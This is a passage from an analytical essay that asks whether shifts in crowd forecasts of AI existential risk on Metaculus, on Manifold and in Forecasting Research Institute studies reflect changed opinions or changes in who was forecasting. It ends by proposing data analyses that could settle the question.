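Forecasters can also be new to a question without being new to the site. An experienced forecaster with an excellent record might have ignored AI risk until GPT-4 appeared, then answered the AI share question for the first time. The Metaculus prediction would give that forecast a lot of weight and could move even though nobody had changed their mind. Some of the roughly 2,000 predictions added to the Ragnarök series between June 2022 and September 2023 probably came from such people. The rise in the Metaculus prediction is good evidence that new users did not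 cause all of the increase, but it doesn't show how much came from changed opinions and how much from established forecasters answering for the first time.

### How much the audience matters

Different groups can give very different answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a public event at Harvard University. Before the event, they were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. When a 2023 survey put almost the same question to AI researchers, the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

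The audience chose to attend, so its members may already have been more worried than average. The comparison isn't exact, since the Harvard question had slightly different wording, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and came more than two years later. But even if those differences explain a good part of the gap, a change in who answers can move the average a great deal. If 400 people with the researchers' average answer a question, and 100 people with the audience's average then join them, the mean rises from 16.2% to 23% without anyone changing their answer.

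The two Manifold markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 may be another example. In early 2025, Yudkowsky's stood at 13% and Randall's at 5%, perhaps because people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to find his market. Those people may also know more about the subject, in which case the higher price could be more accurate.

Alternatively, the prices may differ because the two markets reward different things, since Yudkowsky's closes in 2027 without settling the question. If both groups of traders believed the risk was 13%, these incentives would have had to push Randall's price below 40% of that figure.

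Buying No for profit probably wouldn't push the price that low. At a price of 13%, a No share costs 87 mana and pays 100 in 2030, a return of about 2.9% a year. At 5%, the return is about 1% a year, and most traders could do better elsewhere. Some people presumably bought No at such prices because they thought the risk was low. But Yudkowsky's price may also have been too high, if traders bought Yes because they expected AI danger to get more publicity before 2027. The gap is consistent with an audience effect, but two prices aren't enough to measure its size.

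### The 2022 tournament

In most of the crowd record, the membership is unknown. The Forecasting Research Institute's studies are useful because the institute knows who took part.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. One aim was to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the institute's later review of the results.

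Even after months of discussion, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 12%. If a crowd went from mostly one group to mostly the other, its forecast could change more than fivefold, much more than the doubling on Metaculus.

About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51% against 19%). Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in these risks, so their median may not represent AI experts in general.

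After 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so they don't show whether a change in the crowd would make its long-term forecasts better or worse. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had. On average, they gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, while the experts gave 24.6%. Yet across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

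So if newcomers did lower the Metaculus forecasts, their forecasting skill alone would not show that the new forecasts were more accurate. The result also makes it slightly less likely that the Metaculus prediction was lower than the community prediction simply because skilled forecasters worry less. But the tournament's participants were a different group, and 38 short-term questions are a limited test.

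### Sceptics and worriers in spring 2023

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

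| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their forecasts stayed so far apart.

Only one known panel with fixed membership forecast AI risk at two dates in the spring of 2023. Over the eight weeks between those dates, its sceptics barely changed their forecasts and its concerned participants became somewhat less worried, whereas the Metaculus forecasts roughly doubled at some point between June 2022 and September 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because policymakers and the public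 had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

The panel is weak evidence against a change of opinion in the wider crowd. It began after GPT-4 came out, so its first forecasts may already include a reaction to the model. It also had only 22 members, and the institute selected them because they disagreed strongly, so few held views in the middle, where people may be easier to persuade.

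Changing who is in a group can move its average forecast almost as much as debate does. If each of the project's 22 participants had held the median view of their own group, the overall average would have fallen from 12.6% to 10.1% over the eight weeks of debate. Replacing two of the concerned participants with sceptics at the start would have lowered it to 10.3%.

The disagreement may also last for years. Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. If the Metaculus crowd contains similar groups, its forecast will still depend on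 how many people from each group answer.

Turnover can also lead existing forecasters to change their minds, however. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would take such a change as a sign of new information. On Metaculus, a few newcomers could move the median, and long-standing members could then revise their forecasts in response. An analysis of individual forecasts would count those responses as revisions, even though newcomers had prompted them.

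### A larger panel, asked twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel allows a cleaner comparison, but on a different question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The rating scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

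About 74% of the forecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer. Another 15% moved up by more than that, and 11% moved down by more than that. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because each average covers the same people both times, turnover can't have caused either increase.

The survey question is about AI's importance rather than its risk, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to kill everyone could both choose level 10. Over nine months, most members of one well-informed group changed their views on AI only moderately, and about a quarter made larger changes that mostly cancelled out. If Metaculus forecasters behave the same way, revisions alone would rarely produce a fall as steep as the one in lethality. But people may be less settled on how deadly a catastrophe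 would be than on how important AI is.

The timing also does not fit the fall. Most of the decline on Metaculus happened between February and August 2025, and the panel's first survey ran that summer. Between the two surveys, the Metaculus forecast for near-extinction was roughly level or slightly rising.

### Why 12% and 5% are not a trend

The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% in 2022. The panel's experts put it at 5% in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported when it launched its dashboard. The lower figure could mean that experts became less worried, as the Metaculus crowd did, but it could also reflect a change in which experts were asked.

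However, these are two different groups. The tournament figure comes from 30 AI experts who had volunteered for months of debate about human extinction. The panel answers monthly surveys on topics ranging from robotics to cybercrime, and its experts include economists and industry leaders as well as AI scientists. Some people may belong to both groups, but the institute has not published a comparison of their answers to both.

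Estimates of the overall risk differ by about as much. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the tournament results, reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The panel's experts gave 10%. The comparison is loose because the tournament's experts included specialists in nuclear and biological risks, but if experts had changed their minds only about AI, the total should have fallen by less than half. A panel whose members gave lower estimates for every risk would produce the same pattern even if no one had changed their mind.

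How a question is asked can also affect the estimates. When the institute surveyed the public for the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk ranged from 5% to one in 15 million, depending on whether the survey used percentages or odds and which examples it gave. Asking the tournament's original participants the same question again would be a much better test of whether new forecasters moved the numbers.

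### The records that would settle it

Metaculus could answer most of these questions from its own database. This would require every forecast on the Ragnarök questions, with its date and an anonymous code for the forecaster, along with every reaffirmation and withdrawal.

For lethality, an analyst would take the 226 people who had answered by October 2024 and keep only those who had a forecast in place in both October 2024 and August 2025. Giving each person equal weight at both dates would remove the effect of newcomers, leavers and recency weighting. If this group's median fell from around 68% to around 22%, its members had changed their minds, but if it barely moved, turnover and reweighting caused the overall fall. Some people may have changed their minds without updating their forecasts, so it would also help to repeat the calculation for those who entered a new forecast between the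 two dates.

Explaining the drop in the AI share would take even less data, because only four people joined between the copies with 380 and 384 forecasters. A list of the forecasts made between them would show whether the newcomers or the existing forecasters caused the drop. For the rise between 2022 and 2023, each person's Metaculus join date would separate new users from experienced forecasters who had only just discovered the question.

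On Manifold, the equivalent record is each account's trades. The most informative accounts would be those that traded in both Yudkowsky's and Randall's markets. If the same accounts bought Yes in Yudkowsky's and No in Randall's, different incentives would explain part of the gap. If almost no accounts traded in both, a difference in audience would be a more plausible explanation.

Even Metaculus's downloadable history would narrow the possibilities. Adding up the movements while the number of forecasters stayed the same would show how much of the rise and fall happened without new forecasters.
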